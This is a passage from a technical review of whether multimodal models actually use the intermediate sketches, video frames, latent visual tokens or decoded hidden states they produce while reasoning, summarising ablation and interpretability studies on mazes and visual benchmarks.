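The effect also varies between models on the same task. Bagel-Zebra-CoT has the same base model as ThinkMorph, but on V\* Bench it scored 52.9% with its pictures and 40.3% without them. The labels "decorative" and "harmful" therefore apply to one model on one benchmark and don't show whether visual search generally needs pictures. Answering directly was the most accurate choice in nine of 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark. Bai, Luo and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *UniPath* that no single way of reasoning was best for Bagel on all kinds of questions, although the "visual thoughts" they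 then trained are text, not drawn pictures.

### Conflicting results for the same model

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-OPSD*, also tested ThinkMorph without its pictures and found almost no effect on mazes. Without the pictures, VSP accuracy fell from 75.8% to 73.3%, and the average over nine benchmarks fell from 70.6% to 69.9%. Replacing the pictures with noise also made little difference.

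The gap between a loss of 48 points and a loss of 2.6 is too large to be chance, even though Li, Gao and colleagues used only 120 mazes and Lu and colleagues used 600. One possible cause is that the teams removed the pictures differently. Li, Gao and colleagues let the model reason in text alone, so it could have written out a route that it would otherwise have drawn. Lu and colleagues kept the text the model had written when it was about to draw. But this doesn't explain why noise was also harmless in the first study.

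The prompt is another possible cause. Lu and colleagues posed the mazes in ThinkMorph's training format because, with the standard prompt, the model tended to repeat a worked example instead of solving the given maze. Neither team ran both prompts on the same mazes, so the strong dependence found on VSP has been shown only with the training format.

The studies also disagree about V\* Bench. Without pictures, ThinkMorph scored 64.9% in both. With pictures, its score fell to 58.1% in the study by Lu and colleagues and rose to 67.0% in the study by Li, Gao and colleagues. Lu and colleagues scored answers with fixed matching rules, which tend to give slightly lower results than a judge model. This could explain the difference only if the rules rejected more answers when the model drew pictures.

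Li, Gao and colleagues also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. In V\* Bench questions, the text after a picture attended almost entirely to that picture rather than the original image, whatever the picture showed. Yet removing the picture barely changed accuracy in their tests, so heavy attention to a sketch is weak evidence that the answer depends on it.

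A generated picture can support a mistake. In one of the paper's examples, ThinkMorph had to choose the missing piece of a photograph. It picked piece A because a person's arm seemed to line up, then drew the completed photograph with A in place. It wrote that the piece fitted seamlessly and confirmed A, but the right answer was B. A model that draws the whole picture can smooth over the break that a wrong piece would leave in a real jigsaw. In a second example, blurring at the edges hid the mismatch. These are selected cases, but they undercut the idea that drawing the assembled pieces will expose an error.

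### How early the plan appears

Denoising forms coarse structure before fine detail, so Lu and colleagues tested how much denoising ThinkMorph needs to answer correctly. They ran the denoising in fewer, larger steps from the same starting noise and let the model continue from the rough picture. On VSP, accuracy was 39.0% with one step, 57.8% with four, 69.7% with eight and 72.2% with the full 49.

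A picture made with eight denoising steps led to the same route as the full picture in 65.8% of mazes, while two full pictures generated from different noise led to the same route in 61.2%. The route is therefore visible after about eight steps, and the remaining steps mostly refine the texture. A polished picture does not indicate more careful planning, and about half of the wrong routes ran into a hole whether the picture was rough or finished.

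After one or two steps, the picture is a noisy copy of the maze with no visible path. Yet the model's accuracy was 39.0% with the one-step pictures, compared with 27.3% with a plain copy of the maze. The model's answers may depend on traces of a route that are too faint for a person to see.

The rough pictures were also less harmful than the finished ones on V\* Bench. Accuracy with eight steps was 64.4%, almost the same as with no picture. ThinkMorph correctly answered 15 questions it had got wrong with the finished picture, and missed only 3 it had got right.

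Lu and colleagues used these findings to build a faster method that generates eight-step sketches from different noise until three lead to the same answer. It scored 80.3% on VSP, compared with 71.7% for one full picture, and needed fewer denoising steps. Because the answer comes from a vote, a user who sees only one sketch sees only part of what produced the answer.

### When models receive correct pictures

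A model can fail to benefit from drawing because it draws badly or because it can't use a good drawing. Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), in *MENTISOCULI*, separated the two by giving models correct pictures. Their benchmark has five kinds of puzzle, each at five levels of difficulty:

- *Form Board*: choose the shapes that together fill an outline.
- *Hinge Folding*: rotate a chain of hinged shapes to match an outline.
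- *Paper Fold*: predict where the holes will be when someone punches a folded sheet and opens it.
- *Rush Hour*: move cars out of the way so that a red car can leave a car park.
- *Sliding Puzzle*: slide tiles to restore a photograph.

Unified models that reasoned with pictures they generated did no better overall than models reasoning in text, and often did worse. The comparison for Gemini 2.5 Flash is between the same model's answers with and without generated pictures, while the one for Gemini 3 Pro is between two versions of the model, only one of which generates images.

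The researchers then replaced the models' pictures with correct ones showing every intermediate state. On Form Board, both Gemini image models reached their best scores, far above the text versions. On Hinge Folding and Paper Fold, the correct pictures only raised the models' scores to the level of the text versions. On the two planning puzzles, Rush Hour and Sliding Puzzle, the correct pictures helped little or not at all.

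The Rush Hour result is surprising because a person could find the moves by comparing each picture with the next. The pictures were sufficient, in the sense defined earlier, but the unified models still couldn't work out the answer from them, and supplying the pictures one step at a time didn't help much. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-VL, which only write text, gained considerably more from the same kind of pictures, so the unified models were worse at reading them.

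The models could also do the reasoning. When Zeller and colleagues described Rush Hour in text, giving the position and size of every car, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 did about as well as people who saw the picture.

Zeller and colleagues also used a program to extract the moves shown in the Rush Hour pictures the models drew, and compared them with the moves in the written answers. Even at the easiest level, about half of the puzzles a model solved were correct only in the pictures or only in the text. At that level, the pictures were often right where the text was wrong, but from the second level on, the text was much more successful. When the written moves are right and the pictures are wrong, the model probably did not take its answer from the pictures. The output can still look systematic. The Gemini 3 image model, for example, drew almost exactly one picture for each move in its answer.

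A model also has to choose what to draw. *Reversing the Flow* (2026) had a unified model write its own instructions for editing an image, and found that the model could make plausible edits but couldn't identify which ones would help it understand the image.

Models are quickly getting better at drawing. *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) reports the best results so far on VBVR-Pro-Bench, which tests reasoning through generated images. The results it reports are ahead of those of Nano Banana Pro, the Gemini 3 image model in Zeller and colleagues' study. *Oddin* (2026) argues that interleaved generation is now good enough on suitable tasks for a unified model to act as its own teacher, and trains such a model to replace its pictures with latent tokens. Drawing errors may therefore be less common than in early 2026. VBVR-Pro-Bench requires an image as the answer, so it doesn't test whether a model can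 read a correct picture and answer from it.

### Videos in which the picture is the answer

A video model can solve a maze by generating a clip in which a ball rolls to the exit. It writes nothing afterwards, and a program tracks the ball to find the route. If $t$ is the text before the picture and $v$ is the picture or video, Lu and colleagues write the two kinds of answer as

$$a_{\text{ThinkMorph}} = R(x, t, v), \qquad a_{\text{video}} = \pi(v)$$

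Here $R$ is the model's further reasoning, which can also use the question $x$ and the earlier text. The program $\pi$ uses only the video, so the answer depends on the video by definition. Without the video there is no answer, so the test for dependence used on ThinkMorph doesn't apply. It is still an open question which part of the generation process determined the route, and whether the video shows the order in which the model worked it out.

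The program that reads the output also affects which answers count as correct. The official success score of VR-Bench, a maze benchmark, checks only whether the ball ends near the goal. Published videos from OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 75.0% on it, but only 23.6% of the videos followed a valid route. In some of the others, the ball went through walls.

A natural assumption is that the model reasons as the clip plays, with each frame building on the one before. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, argue that it doesn't. The video models they studied denoise all frames together, so an early frame can draw on a later one. To see what a model had worked out partway through, they computed its current estimate of the finished video:

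$$\hat{x}_0 = x_t - t\,\hat{v}_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the partly denoised video and $\hat{v}_t$ is the predicted direction towards noise. If one value in the video is 0.6 at $t = 0.5$ and the predicted direction is 0.8, the estimate of its final value is 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. In one maze, the early estimates showed a robot taking an upper and a lower route at once, and the upper route then faded. Of 200 examples the researchers inspected, 72% showed several candidate solutions side by side or blended together.

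They also inserted noise to test which part of the process mattered. When they replaced all frames with noise at one denoising step, the score fell from 0.685 to below 0.3. When they replaced one frame at every step, it fell much less, because the model could restore that frame from its neighbours. This fits their account, but the two changes are unequal, since the first erases all progress on the video up to that step and the second leaves every other frame intact. The decoded estimates are better evidence that the solution develops over the denoising steps.

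Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026), in *Video Models Reason Early*, examined when the route through a maze becomes fixed during generation. They measured how much movement the estimated video showed in each square of the maze, and compared this pattern with that of the finished video. On 163 four-by-four mazes, the similarity averaged 93% after 5 of 40 steps. When they added noise to a partly finished video and let the model complete it again, the route usually stayed much the same. Starting from entirely different noise changed the route far more.

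Wang, Cai and colleagues place the decision later, because noise did the most damage around steps 20 to 30 in their tests. The two results may be compatible. A faint second route would lower Newman and colleagues' similarity score only slightly, so the main route could be clear by step 5 while an alternative was still fading. The studies also used different tasks, and the noise test used a model with extra training in visual reasoning.

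The order of frames in a generated video is a poor guide to the order of the model's computation. In a clip of a ball moving through a maze, the ball may reach a fork after three seconds and turn left, but the model filled in the whole route over the course of denoising. A viewer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model chose the left branch only after working through the earlier part of the maze. The clip can therefore show a correct solution but give an unfaithful picture of how the model found it.

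Some failures are easy to see. Lu and colleagues cut the denoising steps of Wan-R1, a video model trained on mazes, from 50 to 2. The share of videos in which the ball reached the goal fell from 80.0% to 54.2%, but at least 90% of the successful videos still showed the shortest route. The failed videos mostly blurred or stalled in a corridor instead of showing a convincing wrong path. Failures were harder to spot in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The box ended up on its target in 95% of rough videos, but about a fifth got there by an illegal path.

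Current video models are also limited in how far ahead they can plan. Zeller and colleagues found that Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 never did better than chance on Rush Hour. Newman and colleagues found that success in mazes dropped sharply once the route reached 12 moves. To handle longer routes, they generated several short videos, each starting from the last frame of the one before. Together with a method for discarding bad routes early, this raised accuracy on long mazes from 7% to 67%. The frame that links two videos is an intermediate sketch in the ordinary sense, because the model receives it as input and continues from it. A researcher could move the ball in that frame and see whether the next video starts from the new position.

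## Sketches decoded from hidden vectors

ThinkMorph turns each picture it generates into pixels and encodes it again before it continues. Latent Sketchpad, a system from Microsoft Research and several partner institutions, skips both steps. Its model generates the vectors that an image encoder would have produced for the next picture and continues reasoning from them. A separate decoder turns these vectors into sketches for people to view, and the model never receives the sketches.

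### How the model produces the vectors

Latent Sketchpad adds a network called a vision head to an existing vision-language model, either Gemma3-12B or Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The head uses the language model's hidden states to predict the $n_v$ vectors that the vision encoder would output for a picture that doesn't exist yet, such as the maze with the first part of the route drawn in.

When the model reaches a marker that opens an image, the head produces the vectors one at a time:

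1. It collects the language model's last-layer hidden states for all earlier pictures, including the original maze, and for the part of the new picture that it has already produced. It projects them into the encoder's vector space.
2. Two attention layers let the new picture draw on the earlier ones, which helps to keep the walls in place.
3. Eight more attention layers let it draw on its own earlier part.
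4. The resulting vector passes through the connector and becomes the language model's next input.

After $n_v$ vectors, a closing marker returns the model to text.

To train the head, the team took the correct picture for each step and ran it through the encoder. If $l_k$ stands for the encoder's vectors for picture $k$ and $l_k^*$ for the head's predictions, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = D(l_k^*, l_k)$$

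Here $D$ is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of numbers. If part of the target is (0.5, −1.0) and the head predicts (0.4, −0.7), the distance is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. The team also tried cosine similarity, which worked slightly less well. It compares only the direction of the vectors, so it would count (1.0, −2.0) as a perfect prediction. Like ThinkMorph's loss, this one doesn't measure whether later steps depend on the picture.

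The team froze the language model while training the head. They had already fine-tuned the model on mazes whose worked solutions alternate between text and pictures, hiding each picture after the first with a probability of 0.5 so that one model could work both with and without visual steps. Comparing the two modes in one model is cleaner than comparing separately trained models, as in the previous section. But hiding pictures also trained the model to find the right moves when they were missing.

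### How the decoder draws them

The decoder uses an image autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a picture into a short code and rebuild the picture from it. A transformer translates the vision encoder's vectors into such a code, and the autoencoder's second network turns the code into pixels. Training updates only the transformer and leaves the vision encoder and the autoencoder frozen.

The training pictures came from Quick, Draw!, a collection of 50 million doodles in 345 categories. The vision encoder encodes a doodle, and the decoder tries to rebuild it. The loss has three terms:

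$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{emb}}$$

The first compares the pixels and gives extra weight to the drawn lines. The second measures how close the predicted code is to the one the autoencoder assigns to the doodle. The third compares vectors for small patches of the picture.

Gemma3 and Qwen2.5-VL do not use the decoder to solve mazes, but it did affect their training. The team passed the training pictures through the encoder and decoder up to three times and used the slightly altered results as input. Without this step, Gemma3 solved 54.2% of the mazes instead of 72.2%.

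In a separate experiment, GPT-4o did receive the rendered sketches, and its success rate rose from 8.6% to 12.4%. (An appendix gives 4.6% for GPT-4o alone.) However, the system supplied sketches only while every move GPT-4o had made was correct, which requires knowing the solution in advance. The result suggests that GPT-4o can benefit from a reliable picture of its position in the maze, but it doesn't show what Gemma3 or Qwen2.5-VL do with their vectors.

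### What the decoder could add or hide

*Latent Sketchpad* tests its decoder by encoding maze pictures, decoding the vectors and comparing the results with the originals. The measure is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which scores how alike two pictures are in many small windows and averages the scores. The paper reports high scores for three different vision encoders, although the decoder had trained on doodles rather than mazes. This rules out the worst possibility, that the decoder produces a plausible maze whatever the vectors contain. Because it never trained on mazes, the decoder is also unlikely to have learned to correct errors in them.

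The scores are less informative about small details. A gap in one wall can change the solution, but it hardly affects the average score because it falls within only a few windows. The test also used vectors from real pictures, while the vision head's vectors are predictions. If a predicted vector lies halfway between "wall" and "no wall", the decoder still produces an image, and a crisp line in that image would hide the uncertainty.

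The decoder could also leave out information that the model uses. It learned to reproduce visible lines, so two sets of vectors that differ in some other way might produce the same sketch. A sketch could also show a detail that never reaches the language model, because the decoder draws from the unconverted vectors and the connector might discard that detail when it converts them.

### Mazes solved in the sketch but not in the answer

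The test set has 500 mazes, each with exactly one solution. The answer is a list of moves ("go forward", "turn left", "turn right"), and every move must be right. The team also checked whether the sketches kept the maze's start, goal and walls, and whether they showed a valid path from start to goal. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Correct answers, text only | Correct answers, with visual vectors | Sketches with the right layout | Mazes with a valid path drawn |
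|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 | 70.0 | 72.2 | 99.3 | 75.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 52.6 | 53.0 | 98.8 | 66.6 |

The vectors helped Gemma3 solve 11 more mazes and Qwen2.5-VL two more. By McNemar's test, a net gain of 11 is significant at the 5% level only if at most seven mazes went from right to wrong. The gain also disappeared when the amount of connector training changed. With the vectors, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 82.0% for a version of Qwen2.5-VL with more of this training, and from 26.8% to 26.6% for a version of Gemma3 with less. On 200 larger mazes, Gemma3 improved from 8% to 10%, a gain of four mazes.

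The last column of the table shows that a valid sketch does not guarantee a correct answer. Qwen2.5-VL drew a valid path in 333 mazes but answered only 265 correctly, so it must have drawn a valid path and still answered wrongly in at least 68. For Gemma3, the figures are 378 and 361, so the minimum is 17. These minimums assume that every correct answer came with a valid sketch, and the true numbers are higher if some did not. Sketch and answer therefore disagree in at least 13.6% of Qwen2.5-VL's mazes and 3.4% of Gemma3's.

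One possible reason is that the model has the right route but makes a mistake when it converts the route into left and right turns. The sketch would then be a better guide to the model's plan than its answer. Alternatively, the vision head, which has direct access to the original maze, may complete the route by itself and ignore the text. In that case, the sketch would show the work of an added component that isn't used to produce the answer. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

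The team argues that the sketches support the reasoning, because Gemma3's sketches were right more often than its text-only answers and its accuracy rose when it sketched. But Qwen2.5-VL had a larger gap between sketches and text-only answers, 14 points compared with Gemma3's 5.6, and its accuracy rose by only 0.4 points. If the models took their moves from the sketches, we would expect Qwen2.5-VL to have gained more than Gemma3.

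The timing of the sketches also limits their influence on the answer. The model writes a block of moves, usually four to six, before the system inserts the marker that starts a sketch, so each sketch depicts moves that are already part of the answer. The last sketch shows the completed route and comes after the last move, so it can't affect the answer. Mazes of these sizes take two or three blocks on average, which leaves one or two sketches that could influence later moves.

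### Models whose vectors nobody draws

Several other models reason with latent tokens, but no decoder normally renders them. They differ mainly in what the tokens learn to imitate.

- **LVR**, from *Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026), learns to reconstruct the encoder's vectors for the part of the image that matters to the question. It scored 71.7% on MMVP, compared with 66.7% for its base model.
- **Mirage**, which Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) present in *Machine Mental Imagery*, learns from compressed features of helper images. Its aim is to give a model something like mental imagery without training it to generate pictures.
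- **Monet** learns from the hidden states of a teacher model that has access to the helper images.
- **SkiLa**, from Tong, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Sketch-in-Latents*, learns from pictures that show steps in a worked solution. A separate encoder turns each picture into 729 vectors, and averaging reduces these to 27. The model learns to produce the 27 vectors between passages of text.

Tong and colleagues call SkiLa's vectors "latent sketch tokens", but they discard the sketch encoder after training and never turn the vectors into pixels. In one example, the model counts pillows on a bed and its text refers to what "the zoomed-in view clearly shows", but a reader has no such view to check. SkiLa scored 84.3% on V\* Bench, compared with 78.5% for its base model and 69.1% for a version trained on the same data with text alone. The vectors therefore seem to have helped during training, but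 this comparison doesn't show whether the finished model uses them.

### What happens when researchers replace the tokens

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, tested whether the input affects the latent tokens and whether the latent tokens affect the answer. For the first test, they gave Monet and LVR 100 questions from five different benchmarks, gave Mirage a set of route-planning puzzles, and compared the tokens at the same position across questions. The tokens were nearly identical, even between different kinds of task, and became more alike as each sequence went on. LVR's tokens had collapsed by the second step and Monet's by the fifth. The hidden states behind ordinary text tokens remained much more varied.

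They then replaced the tokens. Setting all of Monet's tokens to one fixed vector raised accuracy from 82.7% to 83.3% on V\* Bench, but lowered it by 1.0 point on HR-Bench 4K and 0.7 on MME-RealWorld-Lite. Mirage is trained in two stages, and they tested it after each. After the first, four kinds of replacement changed its score by less than a point. After the second, it scored 77.0% with its own tokens, 77.2% with a fixed vector and 76.2% with pure noise, but only 35.5% with tokens close to zero.

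This drop, the only exception, is weak evidence that Mirage uses any information from its tokens. Replacing the tokens with noise also removed any information about the puzzle, yet Mirage did almost as well as with its own tokens. With values near zero, the model began to repeat itself, so that replacement probably disrupted text generation.

The tokens also don't seem to contain much. Li, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 new questions about the same parts of the V\* Bench images. Monet got 23 right with the image, but given only its latent tokens, it did worse than models that guessed from the question text.

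Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, ran similar tests on LVR, Monet and two other models, ILVR and LanteRn. One of their replacements is less artificial than noise or zeros. They took a crop from an unrelated image and converted it into latent tokens with the model's own training procedure, so the tokens looked normal but had nothing to do with the question. They also tried skipping the tokens entirely. The results on V\* Bench, in percent, were:

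| Model | Own tokens | Unrelated crop | Noise | Zeros | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVR | 80 | 81 | 81 | 80 | 81 |
| Monet | 82 | 79 | 80 | 80 | 78 |
| LanteRn | 72 | 71 | 70 | 70 | 71 |
| ILVR | 63 | 61 | 60 | 65 | 46 |

For every model, at least one replacement came within two points of normal accuracy. The researchers argue that one such replacement is enough to show the model doesn't need its own tokens to reach that accuracy. But they compared only accuracy, so changes in individual answers could have cancelled out.

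ILVR's fall to 46% when it skipped the tokens suggests that a model can depend on having tokens in those positions even if their content doesn't matter. An earlier version of Monet is a clearer example. On GQA, a benchmark of multi-step questions, it scored 70.2% with its own tokens and 69.8% with tokens from an unrelated crop, but between 33% and 42% when the tokens were replaced with noise or zeros, or left out.

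In *Beyond Visual Memory*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the latent tokens separately from the markers that open and close them. They used two training stages each of Monet, ILVR and their own new method, MVH. Replacing the contents of the tokens changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 points. When they removed everything between the markers, most versions of ILVR and MVH still solved at least 78% of the questions they had solved only with latent tokens. Erasing the markers instead lowered accuracy by 58.5 points in one version of MVH and 65.1 in the earlier version of ILVR, and on V\* Bench both got stuck producing more latent tokens. Monet and the later version of ILVR were almost unaffected. So for some models, the benefit seems to come largely from a learned signal to switch modes, and not from an imagined picture.

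They also moved tokens from one question to another to see whether the model's answer would change to match. The model gave the other question's answer in 5.3% to 12.7% of cases, less than the 25% expected by chance. This is a stronger result than an unchanged score after adding noise, because the inserted tokens came from real runs.

### Why models ignore their latent tokens

According to Viveiros and colleagues, the main cause is the training data. The helper images are mostly crops of the input image, so the tokens repeat information the model already has. When they trained one version of LanteRn with tokens made from the correct crops and another with empty placeholders, both scored 79%.

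They then changed the data so that the tokens would matter. They masked the key region of each input image but still made the latent tokens from the original, unmasked region. Only the tokens now contained the evidence. The table gives accuracy in percent with different tokens at test time:

| Tokens supplied at test time | Ordinary training | Key region masked |
|---|---|---|
| Made from the correct crop | 79 | 75 |
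| Made from an unrelated crop | 78 | 61 |
| Noise | 79 | 59 |
| Zeros | 80 | 59 |

The model trained on masked images lost 14 to 16 points when its tokens contained the wrong information, while the ordinary model lost at most one. The same architecture can therefore learn to depend on latent tokens. But the researchers supplied the correct tokens in this test, and the model couldn't have produced them itself because the evidence was missing from its input.

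A second experiment used a more realistic task, in which the model had to rotate a Tetris-like shape and pick the result from four options. It scored 86% with tokens made from a correct helper picture, 33% with tokens it generated itself, and 25%, which is chance, with zeros in place of the tokens. Judging by the published sample, the helper picture shows the shape already rotated, so the 86% mostly reflects matching a given answer to the options. Even so, the gap between 86% and 33% shows that the model had learned to rely on its tokens but couldn't produce good ones.

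Viveiros and colleagues traced this to the same collapse that Li, Chen and colleagues had seen. On 300 held-out questions, the tokens that LanteRn generated had an average similarity of 0.97 to 0.98 with one another, where 1 means that they point in the same direction, compared with 0.60 for the tokens they should have matched. A decoder built for such a model would probably draw nearly the same picture for every question.

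In *Reason Through the Latent!*, Park, Jung and Kang (2026) blocked the direct path from image to answer, so that information from the image could reach the answer only through the latent tokens. Accuracy on V\* Bench fell from 77.5% to 38.7% for SkiLa, from 81.2% to 35.6% for LVR and from 79.1% to 36.1% for Monet. Retraining such models under this constraint didn't restore comparable accuracy. SkiLa's "sketches" are evidently far from sufficient to answer the questions.

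### Signs that latent tokens can matter

*ChronoVision* (2026) reports a different result for a model that works out the correct order of a set of images. Inserting the latent tokens from a run with the wrong order into a correct run shifted the later text towards the wrong order, and the opposite swap moved a wrong run towards the correct order. The reasoning followed the inserted content, and this kind of evidence is missing for the other models. The result also fits Viveiros and colleagues' explanation, because a model can't simply read the order of several images off one region of the input.

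The probability of the correct answer can also reveal a dependence on latent tokens that accuracy misses. Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning*, replaced the eight latent tokens that received the most attention from the answer. This probability fell by 4 percentage points in LVR and by 11 in their own version of LVR, whose training rewards tokens for preserving relevant visual evidence. LVR may therefore use its tokens slightly, even though replacing all of them hardly affects its accuracy.

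### Whether the findings apply to Latent Sketchpad

None of these studies tested Latent Sketchpad, and no published experiment seems to have replaced its vectors while keeping the preceding text fixed. Guo and colleagues cite Latent Sketchpad and caution that systems with explicit visual workspaces may behave differently from the ones they tested.

One clear difference is that its vectors haven't collapsed. The decoded sketches keep the walls of each maze about 99% of the time, which would be impossible if the vectors were the same for every maze. But variation alone doesn't guarantee that a model uses the vectors. The tokens in Guo and colleagues' own method also varied from image to image, yet replacing them had little effect.

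Other features of Latent Sketchpad make a shortcut likely. The original maze stays in the model's input, and the moves in each sketch are already in the text, so the model could work out its position without the sketch. Half of the pictures were also hidden during training. But a long series of turns is hard to follow in text, and the team found that models such as o3-pro often lose track of their position as they move deeper into a maze. A sketch that marks the position could help, so the model may depend on its sketches more on long routes.

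A researcher could fairly easily test directly whether the model uses its sketch. After the first block of moves, they could replace the head's vectors with the encoder's vectors for the same maze, but with the drawn route ending in a different cell. These would be ordinary image vectors, unlike noise or zeros. The model would be using its sketch if its next moves started from the new cell, and relying on the text if they continued from the old one.

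### Putting the imagined picture into words

Li, Chen and colleagues also built CapImagine, a model that describes intermediate images in words instead of representing them with latent tokens. They started from Monet's training data, in which helper images show enlarged regions, marks or added lines. They had another model, Qwen3-VL-4B, write a short description of what each helper image shows, such as a highlighted number in a table. They inserted these descriptions into the worked solutions, smoothed the transitions, and removed examples with ambiguous questions or wrong reasoning. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the 17,000 examples that remained of the original 125,000.

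The table gives accuracy in percent. A dash marks a test that they didn't report:

| Model | V\* Bench | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | MME-RealWorld-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.4 | 68.0 | 63.8 | 45.8 |
| Monet | 83.3 | 71.0 | 68.0 | 46.9 |
| Monet, trained on the same 17,000 examples | 79.6 | 70.7 | 67.9 | – |
| CapImagine without the descriptions | 82.7 | 74.1 | 69.8 | 53.5 |
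| CapImagine | 85.9 | 74.1 | 70.7 | 54.8 |

CapImagine beat Monet on all four benchmarks, and it also led by 5.9 points on questions about tables and 14.7 on jigsaws. The model in the fourth row was trained in the same way as CapImagine, but with a single placeholder token in place of each description. It still beat Monet on three of the four benchmarks, so much of CapImagine's advantage seems to come from the cleaner data and from training without latent tokens. Adding the descriptions raised scores by 3.2 points on V\* Bench and 5.4 on jigsaws, but made no difference on HR-Bench 4K.

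The descriptions affect CapImagine's answers. When another model rewrote them to support a wrong conclusion, accuracy fell from 85.9% to 22.5% on V\* Bench and from 74.1% to 24.0% on HR-Bench 4K. Li, Chen and colleagues contrast these drops with the tiny effects of replacing latent tokens. As in Liu and colleagues' tests of crops, the comparison isn't quite fair, because only the corrupted text supported a wrong answer. Guo and colleagues' swaps are a closer comparison. They inserted real tokens from other questions, and the answer still rarely changed to match them.

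CapImagine's reasoning is easier to inspect than that of Monet or Latent Sketchpad because the reader and the model receive the same words, with no decoder that could add or hide anything. Li, Chen and colleagues present CapImagine as a way to expose the weakness of current latent methods, not as the best solution, and they acknowledge that language is coarser than what vectors could in principle hold. One sentence is enough to describe a right turn after the second junction, but a description of every wall in a large maze would be long and easy to get wrong.

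## Drawing hidden states with the model's own image generator

Braun and colleagues' V-Lens uses a unified model's own image generator to draw the hidden state the model computed for a word it read or wrote. The researcher chooses the word and can get a picture whether or not the model drew anything while it reasoned. Unlike Latent Sketchpad's decoder, the V-Lens needs no training.

### From a hidden state to a picture

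In the earlier elephant example, the question is "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?", and the researchers take the state of "animal" as it enters some layer $\ell$. In a separate run, the model processes the request "a photo of a thing". At a chosen layer $R$, the researchers replace the state of "thing" with the state of "animal", which is the only information carried over from the question. The model then finishes processing the request and draws an elephant.

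States at different layers have different averages and spreads, so the researchers first convert the state $h$ into a vector $v$ that suits layer $R$:

$$v = \mu_R + s_R \frac{D(h - \mu_\ell)}{\lVert D(h - \mu_\ell) \rVert}, \qquad D = \mathrm{diag}\left(\frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_\ell}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average state at a layer, $\sigma$ is the spread of each coordinate, and $s_R$ is the typical distance between a state and the average at layer $R$. Suppose states had only two coordinates, with $h = (5, 3)$ and $\mu_\ell = (2, 1)$. Subtracting the average leaves (3, 2). If the first coordinate varies equally at both layers and the second varies twice as much at layer $R$ as at layer $\ell$, rescaling gives (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by that length gives (0.6, 0.8). With $s_R = 10$ and $\mu_R = (1, 0)$, the result is (1, 0) + 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (7, 8).

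The averages and spreads come from ordinary text passages, so the researchers never fit the conversion to pictures. Subtracting the average matters a great deal in some models. Without this step, Bagel drew the right unnamed object for none of the 35 questions, down from 10.

To choose $R$, they read 12 concrete words, such as "piano", from a plain sentence and looked for the latest layer at which the model still drew all of them recognizably. With layers counted from zero, this was layer 8 of 28 in Bagel and layer 27 of 28 in Show-o2, so Show-o2 receives the state at its last layer.

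### Earlier ways to read hidden states

mischief (2026), in *the logit lens zoo*, loosely defines a lens as anything that turns a model's internal activations into output a person can more or less interpret. The best-known example, the logit lens, applies the model's final word-prediction step to an earlier state and lists the likeliest words. The tuned lens first applies a learned linear map for each layer, and the Jacobian lens uses averaged derivatives to estimate how the state would affect the final layer. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) put a state into a new prompt and had a language model describe it in words. The V-Lens uses the same construction with a picture as the reply.

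*Diffusion Lens* (Toker, Orgad and colleagues, 2024) presents the closest earlier method that produces pictures. It draws them from the intermediate layers of an image generator's text encoder, the part that processes the user's request. Common animals such as kangaroos appeared as early as layer 8 of 24, while rarer ones such as the dik-dik mostly appeared only in the top layers. That encoder processes only requests for pictures, whereas the V-Lens can be used on questions that have nothing to do with drawing.

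Other methods use images or videos to show what happens inside vision models. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025) uses a diffusion model to show what individual parts of an image encoder contribute. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2026) train networks to rebuild images from hidden layers. In *TRANSPORTER*, Stergiou (2026) generates videos to show what drives a vision-language model's predictions.

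### How often the picture shows the right object

Three vision-language models judge each V-Lens picture without access to the question. They choose between the intended object, an alternative, both, or neither. A picture counts as correct if two judges pick the intended object, and a hidden state counts as correct if two of three pictures from different random seeds are correct. The panel was right on 146 of 156 pictures with known content. Three people who each rated 600 pictures agreed with the panel on 95%, 93% and 88% of them. The short list of options makes the test easier, because a judge could accept a similar but wrong animal if the alternative is a tree.

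One test used 20 words with two meanings. Each word appeared twice in a sentence, once with each meaning, such as a whiskered seal and a red wax seal. A model succeeded on a word if the picture for each occurrence showed the meaning used there. Averaged over both orders of the two meanings, Bagel succeeded on 12.5 words, and Show-o2, SenseNova-U1 and HunyuanImage-3.0 succeeded on 15 each. The pictures therefore depend on the context as well as the word.

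A harder test used 30 pairs of questions about objects that the text describes but never names. The two descriptions in each pair end with the same word. For example, one pair used "the huge land animal with a long trunk and tusks" and "the whiskered Arctic animal with flippers and long tusks", and the researchers read the hidden state of "tusks" in each. This pair counted as a success only if one picture showed an elephant and the other a walrus. Show-o2 succeeded on 8 pairs, HunyuanImage-3.0 on 6, SenseNova-U1 on 4 and Bagel on 2.

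To estimate chance, Braun and colleagues randomly swapped the intended objects within pairs and rescored the test. The chance scores are half the real scores, so no pair came out the wrong way round. For Show-o2, the probability that all eight pairs would come out the right way round by luck is $(1/2)^8$, or about 0.004. The probability is 1/4 for Bagel's two pairs and about 0.06 for SenseNova-U1's four, so neither of those results is statistically significant.

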